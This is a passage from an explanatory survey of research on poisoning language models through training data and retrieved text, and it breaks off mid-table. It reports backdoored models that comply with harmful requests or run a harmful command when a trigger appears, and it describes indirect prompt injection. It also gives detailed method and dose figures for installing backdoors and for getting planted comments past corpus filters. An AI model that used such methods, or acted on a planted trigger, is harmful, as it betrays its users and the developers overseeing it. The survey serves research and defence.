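# Poisoning language models through training data and through retrieved text: how much a small amount of content can steer outputs

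## The two ways planted text can reach a language model's answer

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is often a short word or a piece of one. The probability of each token depends both on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. An outsider without access to the model itself can therefore try to change its output by planting text where developers gather training data or where the model will look things up while answering.

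Poisoning is the planting of content so that a model that learns from it or reads it behaves as the planter wants. Training-time poisoning changes the model's weights, while inference-time poisoning adds text to the model's context and leaves the weights unchanged ("inference" means running a trained model). How much content a planter needs is a separate question for each route, and the answers are easy to confuse because researchers express them as shares of quite different totals.

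### How text gets into the weights

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, usually from the web, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the error is −log *p*. This is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Text that the model already predicts well changes the weights very little, while improbable text changes them more. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so a planted paragraph changes the weights by the same rule as a page from a reference work, unless the developer has filtered one of them out beforehand.

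*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. Developers can't commission or read that much text, so they scrape it from the web. The dataset is often only a list of links to content on other people's servers, and usually no single organisation controls all of that content.

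Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. In OpenAI's InstructGPT pipeline, which Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, the developer first fine-tunes the model by continuing the same kind of training on a small, chosen set of ideal replies. People then compare replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant toward replies that the second model scores highly.

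Outsiders contribute to post-training data too. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists public collections of worked reasoning problems that developers download and train on. The collections range from about 1,000 examples to 5.7 million, and the most popular gets about 76,000 downloads a month. Ten planted examples would make up 1% of the smallest collection and about 0.0002% of the largest.

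### How text gets into the context

A conversation with a deployed assistant usually begins with a system prompt, in which the application's developer describes the job, followed by the user's question. Much of the remaining text may come from neither the developer nor the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes how tools such as a web browser add text to the conversation. The model calls the tool, the application appends the tool's response as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer text. An agent, a system that works through a task in many such steps, may repeat this loop dozens of times, and each round can bring in text written by strangers.

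Retrieval-augmented generation works the same way but searches a chosen database instead of the open web. A search component finds passages relevant to the question and places them in the context before the model answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that this lets an operator change the information the system draws on without retraining the model. Anyone else who can write to the database can also change that information.

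A model's context is limited, typically by a maximum number of tokens per request. According to OpenAI, when a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, ChatGPT drops some of it and favours keeping the newest and most relevant parts. A planted page can therefore affect an answer through the context only if the system retrieves it and shows it to the model, which is called exposure for short.

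Some assistants keep notes between sessions and put them back into the context later. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of planted social media content, explains that the system supplies this stored memory as trusted context, so planted content that gets into it affects every request that recalls it, for as long as the memory lasts. This still counts as inference-time poisoning because the weights have not changed, but the effect can persist across sessions, somewhat like that of poisoned training data.

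### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The two routes match the distinction Vassilev and colleagues draw between attacks on the training stage and attacks on a deployed model. They write that an attacker needs control over some of the training data to poison it, and "resource control", the power to alter documents or web pages that the model will take in at runtime, to plant text for a deployed model.

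Their glossary, however, defines poisoning more narrowly than we do above, limiting it to attacks during training and classing planted web pages as indirect prompt injection. Yet they also call tampering with a retrieval database "knowledge base poisoning", so they do not quite keep to the narrow definition themselves. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, likewise limit the term to training and fine-tuning. They complain that it is underspecified, since some researchers mean only tampered data while others include tampering with the training procedure itself. Chaudhari and colleagues speak of train-time and test-time poisoning, which is close to the wide sense. The clear advantage of the wide sense is that it lets us ask how much planted text is needed for both routes.

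A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from planted examples and shows only when a particular trigger is in the input. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as a fixed string of characters, from triggers based on a property of the text, such as its syntax. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists tokens, whole sentences and writing styles as possible triggers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, because otherwise users would notice the behaviour and grow suspicious.

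Rarity probably also helps the planter because no other text in the corpus trains the model on what should follow a phrase that occurs nowhere else. A false claim about a famous person, by contrast, has to outweigh everything accurate that others have written. Much training-time poisoning also uses no special trigger, since the planter may want a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Fendley and colleagues treat this case as an "identity trigger", which leaves the input unchanged. The number of documents needed to install a backdoor is therefore weak evidence of how many would install a false belief.

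### Claims and instructions

A planted claim is a statement that the model takes as evidence and may repeat, such as that a certain clinic has the best results in town. A planted instruction is a command that the model may follow. Security researchers call planting instructions in outside material indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the text comes from a third party rather than the user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with early demonstrations using retrievable web content.

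*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a model would follow instructions in a web page by comparing prompt injection with an older attack on databases. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation and fix the vulnerability at its root. A language model makes no such distinction and predicts the next token from all the text in its context.

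Developers try to train models to make this distinction. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions, with the company's own root rules at the top and system, developer and user messages below them. Tool outputs and quoted text have "No Authority", so the model should ignore any instructions they contain unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them. This ranking is a norm for the model's behaviour, which is weaker than a barrier in the software, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability this way.

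A ranking of authority does not protect against planted claims, because an assistant that disregarded every statement in the pages it retrieved would have no reason to retrieve them. Someone with legitimate control of a text can also plant claims in it, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* discusses the case of a provider that controls the description of its own product. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tests security agents on tasks seeded with traps, separates planted instructions from planted claims in its taxonomy. Some traps try to make the agent follow an instruction, while others fabricate evidence or bias the agent toward a wrong hypothesis.

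In practice, a text can be both a claim and an instruction, as when a message invents a good reason for the action it requests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Filtering out such text becomes as hard as recognising a lie.

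During pretraining, a model learns to predict a command in a document as it would any other text, and does not carry it out. Someone who wants to plant a behaviour rather than a belief has to supply text from which the model can learn that behaviour, typically examples of it.

### Footprint and effect

The footprint of planted content is how much of it there is, measured as a count of documents, words or tokens, or as a share of a stated total.

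The effect is a difference between two probabilities. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers on different runs. Write B for the target behaviour, for instance naming a certain brand:

effect = P(B with the planted text) − P(B without it)

If an assistant names the brand in 40% of runs with the planted text and in 30% without it, the effect is 10 percentage points, but reporting a 40% success rate would make it look much larger. Fendley and colleagues use "attack success rate" for how reliably the planted behaviour appears, and "efficiency" for how the result relates to the amount of poisoned data. Success rate and effect are nearly the same for a bizarre behaviour that never occurs naturally, but they can differ widely when the behaviour is recommending a popular product.

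Exposure complicates matters at inference time. Suppose the planted text changes answers only in runs where the system retrieves it. Then:

effect = P(exposure) × [P(B given exposure) − P(B in those same runs without the planted text)]

When B is the event that the model names the planted item, P(B given exposure) is the conditional mention rate. Suppose the system retrieves the planted text in 10% of runs, and in those runs the text raises the rate of naming the brand from 5% to 55%. The overall mention rate then rises by 5 percentage points. An experimenter who pastes the passage into the context sets the probability of exposure to 1 and measures only the change that exposure causes. This is useful to measure, but it leaves out whatever the planter must do to get the page retrieved. Training experiments often leave out a similar step, because experimenters place the document in the corpus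 themselves, whereas a planter's document would have to get through collection and filtering before the model could learn from it.

### The same sentence under different totals

In an invented example, someone adds a 20-word sentence to an 800-word web page. A developer later includes the page in a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion words. Separately, a search engine shows one assistant a 40-word snippet of the page that happens to include the sentence, and another assistant reads the whole page along with nine others of the same length.

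| Total | Words in it | Share that the 20 words make up |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | 10 trillion | 0.0000000002% |
| Ten pages read for one answer | 8,000 | 0.25% |
| The page itself | 800 | 2.5% |
| The search snippet | 40 | 50% |

All four shares are correct and describe the same sentence, but the largest is 250 billion times the smallest. When an assistant answers from the snippet, the rest of the 10 trillion words is not in its context, so dividing by them makes any influence look surprisingly large. Dividing by the snippet makes influence look too easy, because it leaves out how pages compete to be the one the search engine shows. The choice of total matters a great deal for search agents, which can read short insertions inside long pages.

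### What "disproportionate" can mean

In the plainest sense, a small amount of content steers outputs when a small share of the text has a large effect. Given the table above, this standard seems fairly easy to meet, because almost any page that changes an assistant's answer is a tiny share of the web, including an honest page that states a correct fact.

A stronger claim is that the effect does not shrink as the total grows. If a planter needs 0.01% of a corpus, that means 100 documents in a corpus of a million but 100,000 in a corpus of a billion, so a larger corpus gives the model some protection. If 100 documents are enough in both, the share needed falls a thousandfold and that protection disappears. The finding that about 250 documents can install a backdoor in models of several sizes is a claim of this kind. For a model that retrieves text while answering, the total that might grow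 is instead the number of competing pages on a subject or the amount of other text in the context.

Text about one subject can also have a disproportionate effect by changing answers about many others. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, that training even quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects" on the model's understanding of what it is. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even when this does not serve the person. A model trained on it might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. They present this as a risk of a developer's deliberate training, so it gives only some reason to expect that planted training data could have similarly broad effects. A retrieved page affects only the answers for which the system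 retrieves it, and it is gone when the conversation ends unless something writes it into memory.

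## Backdoors from a near-constant number of training documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that they had planted one simple backdoor in models of very different sizes using 250 documents each time. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the percentage of poisoned text hardly mattered for this backdoor (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). Before 2025, researchers studying pretraining poisoning had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison.

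### The pretraining experiment

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) had found that this ratio, called "Chinchilla-optimal", makes the best use of a given computing budget. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text.

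Model size and data size rise together in that series, so their effects can't be separated. The team therefore also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which brought the total to eight combinations of model and data. Testing each combination with three amounts of poison gave 24 configurations, and the team ran each with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

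The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because it could make a model useless on any page that contains the phrase. Anthropic explains in its account of the study that gibberish is also convenient to measure. It appears directly in a pretrained model, whereas a behaviour such as writing insecure code appears reliably only after fine-tuning.

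The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average training error over a text. If the model gave the *i*-th of *N* tokens the probability *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp[ (1/*N*) × Σ (−log *p*ᵢ) ]

Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. A model that gave every token in a text a probability of one in a hundred would have a perplexity of 100. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The team had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

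The number of documents needed for the attack to work was nearly constant across model sizes. With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and perplexity ended more than 200 points higher with the trigger than without it. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. The strength of the effect varied more. In Anthropic's charts, the 600M model finished with an increase of about 240 at 250 documents, and the three larger models finished with increases of roughly 400 to 520. At 500 documents, all four finished between about 355 and 460.

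The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600M model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13B model's 260 billion. If the attack's success had depended on the share of poisoned tokens, matching the 600M model's share in the 13B model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

The timing of the effect is perhaps better evidence than the end result. In the 7B and 13B models, perplexity after the trigger stayed low until the model had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then climbed steeply. In the 600M models, the climb began somewhat later, after about 150 to 250 documents, whether the model trained on half, the usual or double the amount of clean text. So with model size held fixed, a fourfold change in clean data barely moved the threshold. The timing also explains why 100 documents failed, since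 those runs ended before the point at which perplexity rose in the others.

### Share, density and order

The team also tried a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. This is less crude than teaching it to produce gibberish, because the model has to keep writing sensibly. To save computing time, the team resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B instead of pretraining new models. Pythia 6.9B is an open model whose developers have published saved copies from many points in its training.

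The first experiment varied the poisoned share of the training data between 0.1% and 5%. Runs with a lower share processed much more clean text before reaching a given number of poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate at that number was about the same in every run.

The number of poisoned examples needed to teach the model the backdoor depended somewhat on how densely they were packed into training batches. A training program processes examples in batches and updates the weights once per batch. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they filled 50% of a batch instead of 10%. The researchers hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and dense packing uses many examples on each update. They think real attacks would rarely put many poisoned documents in the same batch.

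The test of data order started from copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and almost at the end. Each copy then trained on batches that contained only poisoned examples. All three reached high attack success after four batches, so it did not matter how much clean text the model had already learned from. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so four batches contained over 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250, though the behaviour and the set-up were also different. The result fits the idea that the number of training updates on poisoned data limits the attack.

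### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. As they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, whether the backdoor worked again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples.

They also had a program search for a simple formula that fits the results. With *n* training examples in total and *β* poisoned ones, it found for Llama

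success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

With no poison this is close to zero, and with plenty of poison it levels off at 86%. Under the formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data thus adds about four examples, whereas the number needed would grow a hundredfold if it depended on the poisoned share of the data. The team warns that other formulas might fit just as well, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the raw results also show a weak dependence on *n*. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

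The learning rate and the order of the training data affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. In the GPT-3.5 tests, lowering the learning rate (how far each update shifts the weights) by a factor of 16 raised the requirement from 20 examples to 90. Poison worked best when mixed evenly through the data. When all of it came first, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. When all of it came last, 100 or more examples worked but small numbers did not, and the model needed more poison after a long stretch of clean fine-tuning than after a short one. The team has no good explanation for this last result. It is a small exception to their finding that the requirement stays nearly constant, and it conflicts slightly with the Pythia test, in which earlier clean text made no difference.

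### Why the count might matter more than the share

One likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the rare trigger, so adding more of them does little to correct the backdoor directly. In the Llama tests, even the clean examples of refusal lacked the trigger, and nothing in the data contradicted the backdoor. This explanation is an inference from how training works. Souly and colleagues do not propose it, and their experiments do not isolate it.

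Some support comes from a case in which share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction *ε* of the training tokens, with larger fractions than backdoor studies use, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

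Here *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and how far its training has gone. If a developer doubles the clean text and the corrupted text stays the same, *ε* falls by about half and the damage shrinks by a factor of 2^*a*. Dilution protects the model because the rest of the corpus counteracts the corrupted text's effect on the same ordinary predictions. Clean text does little to counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger, because it seldom contains that trigger.

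Souly and colleagues suggest, citing earlier research, that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. If so, this greater efficiency could offset the dilution from extra clean text, and the required number of poisoned documents would stay flat as model and dataset grow together. But efficiency can't fully explain the result, because the number also hardly changed when the team doubled or halved the training data for a model of fixed size, where there was no gain in efficiency to offset the dilution.

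The hypothesis about successive updates offers another explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. Poisoned documents scattered thinly through a corpus mostly land in separate batches, so 250 of them affect roughly 250 training updates, however large the corpus. The team says this needs further investigation.

None of these explanations implies that the number stays constant however large the corpus gets. Clean training slowly weakens a backdoor, and a larger corpus puts more of it between poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, one comes up about every 48 million tokens in a corpus of 12 billion, every billion tokens in a corpus of 260 billion, and every 44 billion tokens in a corpus of 11 trillion, the size that NIST's taxonomy mentions for a very large model. If a model forgets more between two poisoned documents than it learns from each,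 250 would no longer be enough. Souly and colleagues saw no sign of this, but their largest corpus was about 40 times smaller than 11 trillion tokens.

### How the number varies between set-ups

Earlier studies had used small amounts of poison, but without varying the amount of clean data around it. Wan and colleagues (2023) needed only about 100 poisoned examples during instruction tuning to make the language model T5 treat arbitrary phrases as negative. Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted several backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reports that the gibberish attack worked at 0.001%. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of all sizes on the same amount of text, so their results could not show whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or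 a fixed number of documents. The distinction matters for large models because 0.1% of the 13B model's corpus would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times what Souly and colleagues used.

Bowen and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning during fine-tuning. In Abbas and colleagues' summary, a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors from mild poisoning much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs also stays constant, attacks would get easier as models grow, and Souly and colleagues draw that conclusion.

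*PoisonForge* (2026) makes the role of size look less clear. Sun, Suri and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught a model to include a chosen item, such as a place or a year, in its answers whenever it was given a particular writing task, such as composing a poem from a title. The task set off the behaviour, so there was no trigger phrase. The poisoned examples made up about 1% of the training examples and, in a typical configuration, 1.8% of the tokens.

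On the poem task, the average success rate over all models and settings was 38.8%, while each model's most vulnerable setting gave between 57.1% and 91.5%. The averages on two other writing tasks were 22.0% and 12.3%. The effect of poisoning is probably somewhat smaller than these raw rates, because a poem may well mention a common animal without any poisoning. The task and the length of the required answer predicted success well, and longer answers were harder to poison. Model size was not a significant predictor.

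The training method mattered most. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Attacks had an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, against 4.7% when training updated all the weights. Sun and colleagues think that LoRA concentrates the poisoned signal in fewer weights, whereas full fine-tuning dilutes it. Training the model to predict the instructions as well as the replies also cut the success rate, from 38.6% to 17.7%. The threat from ten poisoned examples therefore depends heavily on the developer's choices. PoisonForge does not test whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, because it always used the same amount of clean data.

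The number of poisoned examples needed for a trigger-based backdoor also varies greatly between set-ups. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports about even odds of success with 19 poisoned examples in one LoRA experiment, and over 90% with 23. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) carried out 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that uses software tools. They found that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, determined whether a backdoor took hold, but that none did with fewer than 750. This supports the main claim of Souly and colleagues but undercuts treating 250 as a general constant. The number needed may be nearly independent of the amount of clean data and still differ thirtyfold between two behaviours, models or training methods.

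### How far the headline result reaches

Davies and Gal (2025), two of the paper's authors, wrote when announcing its finding that 250 documents can suffice "regardless of model size or training data volume". That claim is too broad, because the team tested only corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and its largest models had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading ones. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety rules. Earlier work had found such behaviours harder to plant than gibberish.

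Researchers have planted backdoors in larger models than these. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing detection methods that contains roughly 800 poisoned models with up to 70 billion parameters. However, the poison made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning examples, and 10% for most models. This shows that size does not make a model immune, but it is not evidence about the effect of very small amounts of poisoned pretraining data.

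After Souly and colleagues planted the language switch in Pythia, they continued training on clean text only, and the backdoor faded slowly. Three versions with different arrangements of the poison all started with nearly perfect success but faded at different speeds, and the team did not think three cases were enough to explain why. In the Llama tests, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

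An attacker can't count on the poisoned documents coming last in pretraining, and even if they do, post-training follows.

### Whether backdoors survive post-training

Souly and colleagues simulated alignment training by giving their language-switching models examples of German questions with English answers. In Pythia, this cut the backdoor's success to almost nothing. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. These results probably overstate what a developer could achieve, because the examples targeted the planted behaviour, which a real developer would not know about. The team says it did not assess whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training and did not demonstrate a complete attack from web page to finished assistant.

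Earlier findings on whether backdoors survive later training are mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor in the study by Zhang and colleagues survived, but the backdoors for bypassing safety rules mostly did not. Abbas and colleagues say that both kinds in that study survived. The first account is more likely to be right, because Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both the Souly and Zhang papers. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data.

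*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that stopped working after further training on clean data. Poisoning 2% of the examples in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates ideal replies, produced a success rate above 90%. The model was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies. When the DPO data was clean, the model's replies scored alike with and without the trigger.

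In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues published *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which tracks the effect of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. The poison was meant to make the models run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. The researchers then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

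With the more effective of two trigger types, the finished 4B agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, and in 50.9% of individual tries. For the less effective type, the rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. Allowing 32 tries makes a weak backdoor look stronger, since even a 2% chance per try gives nearly even odds of at least one success over 32 independent tries. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The poisoning did cause the behavior, since agents trained without poison never issued the command. On ordinary benchmarks, the poisoned agents did about as well as the clean ones.

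Supervised fine-tuning made this backdoor appear more often, and later post-training did not remove it. For the more effective trigger at 4B, the rate over 32 tries was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model has little chance to show the behaviour because it has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies. Fine-tuning taught the format, which allowed the behaviour to appear. The clean DPO data concerned safe conversation and had nothing to do with the trigger, which may be why DPO had so little effect.

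These results used a poison dose of 0.1%, though, which is about 500,000 documents, judging by the study's figures for smaller doses. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, mostly with the weaker trigger and with only one run per setting. In most of these runs, they made the corpus proportional to the model's size, as Souly and colleagues had done. The table shows the results for the weaker trigger after all post-training.

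| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of corpus | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
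| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With the stronger trigger, 250 documents also gave 0.0% at all three sizes, so 250 documents had no measurable effect on this behaviour after this post-training.

This test is not quite comparable to the 2025 result, because its documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. The runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a closer match, but the 4B agent still succeeded in only 0.07% of individual tries.

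The table doesn't settle whether the effect depends on the number of documents or their share of the training data, either. The same 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three models, which fits neither explanation. Single runs are too noisy to settle the question. At the full dose, three runs of the 4B model that differed only in random seed ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Vulnerability rose steadily with model size when the corpus and the share of poison were fixed. At the full dose with the stronger trigger, the average rate over 32 tries rose from 13.1% at 0.6B to 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. This agrees with Bowen and colleagues but differs from PoisonForge, where the models came from several families and the poison entered only in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train one. They call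 the effect of scale on persistence the most consequential open question.

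## Planted claims in training data, and what filtering and later training remove

A planted claim might be a preference for one car maker over another, a medical falsehood or a flattering view of a government. It needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. But unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger, it has to compete with everything else in the corpus on that subject.

### Competition with the rest of the corpus

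The training rule itself gives a rough idea of how this competition works. Suppose a corpus completes a certain sentence in only two ways, and a fraction *f* of the completions are false. If the model gives the false completion probability *q*, its average error on that sentence is

error = −*f* log *q* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *q*)

Training pushes *q*, the model's probability of giving the false version of a claim, toward *f*, the fraction of the corpus's statements of that claim that are false, because the loss is smallest when the two are equal. If a trigger phrase occurs only in planted text, every completion that follows it is planted, so *f* is 1 however large the corpus gets. For an ordinary claim, *f* depends on how many accurate statements the corpus contains. Raising *f* to about 10% takes 11 false statements if there are 100 accurate ones, and about 11,000 if there are 100,000.

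Real models generalise between sentences, so the formula is only a guide, but several experiments roughly match it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the pretraining corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters trained on two conflicting versions of the same facts. The models gave the two versions nearly equal probabilities, for instance 43% and 41% in GPT-2 XL. Facts with only one version got 60% to 66%.

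Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the mix. They continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts, and changed how much of that text gave a plausible wrong answer. With 10% false text, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50% it was 27% to 33%, and with 90% or more it was over 55%. Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version, so at an even split the true and false answers came out roughly level. (The abstract gives the figure of over 55% for false shares from 50% upward, but the detailed results reach it only at 90%.)

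These percentages are shares of the text on the subject, since the added training contained nothing else. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. This fits the competition account badly, because the original pretraining presumably contained many more accurate statements about the common facts.

### From a web page to a training corpus

In all these experiments, the researchers put the false text into the training data themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) had already shown that outsiders could alter a substantial fraction of some web datasets at reasonable cost, and proposed low-overhead defences. It covered known sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus.

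Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the rest of the web. They asked how likely it is that text a stranger adds to an ordinary page, as a public comment, ends up in a training corpus. They split this inclusion probability into three terms, each conditional on the one before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

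= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

The first term comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training corpora draw on. For the second, the team took saved copies of pages and replaced real comments with planted passages averaging 37.5 words. Software that turns web pages into plain text kept the planted comments 71.9% of the time. The team then applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder. Multiplying these three pass rates gives the 5.5%.

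The filters removed most of the planted text, but did not single it out. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the team does not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. Rewording the planted comments over several rounds to suit the filters did not significantly increase how often they passed.

The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. Among pages with comments, the estimate is about 4%. Both figures are probably too high, because the first term counts every page with comments as one where an attacker could post. In the team's breakdown of commenting systems, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall figure to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated because they could not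 see protections against bots in saved pages. They tested no live websites, to avoid harming anyone, and used only one set of filters.

The paper points out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3. But the 0.13% is a share of a raw crawl, and someone would have to try every page to reach it, while Wikipedia's share is of a filtered corpus. The paper also estimates that someone could get 250 documents into a corpus by trying between 100,000 and a million pages. That many documents installed a gibberish backdoor in an experiment, but they averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a 37.5-word comment is only about 50 tokens.

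Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but the team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. When the team revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code, three-quarters of the slots held separate frames whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers.

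### How far small doses shift a preference

Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, to test the effect of such text in a corpus. The planted passages favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and gave varied reasons. The team wrote 60 passages for each of three pairs of rivals, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a test passage favouring the promoted company than to the same passage with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%.

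The team then fine-tuned every model on ordinary chat and safety examples with no planted text. The table gives the rise in score, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size. The token counts follow from the size of each corpus.

| Model | Planted tokens at 0.001% | Rise at 0.001%, before fine-tuning | Rise at 0.001%, after | Rise at 0.1%, before | Rise at 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
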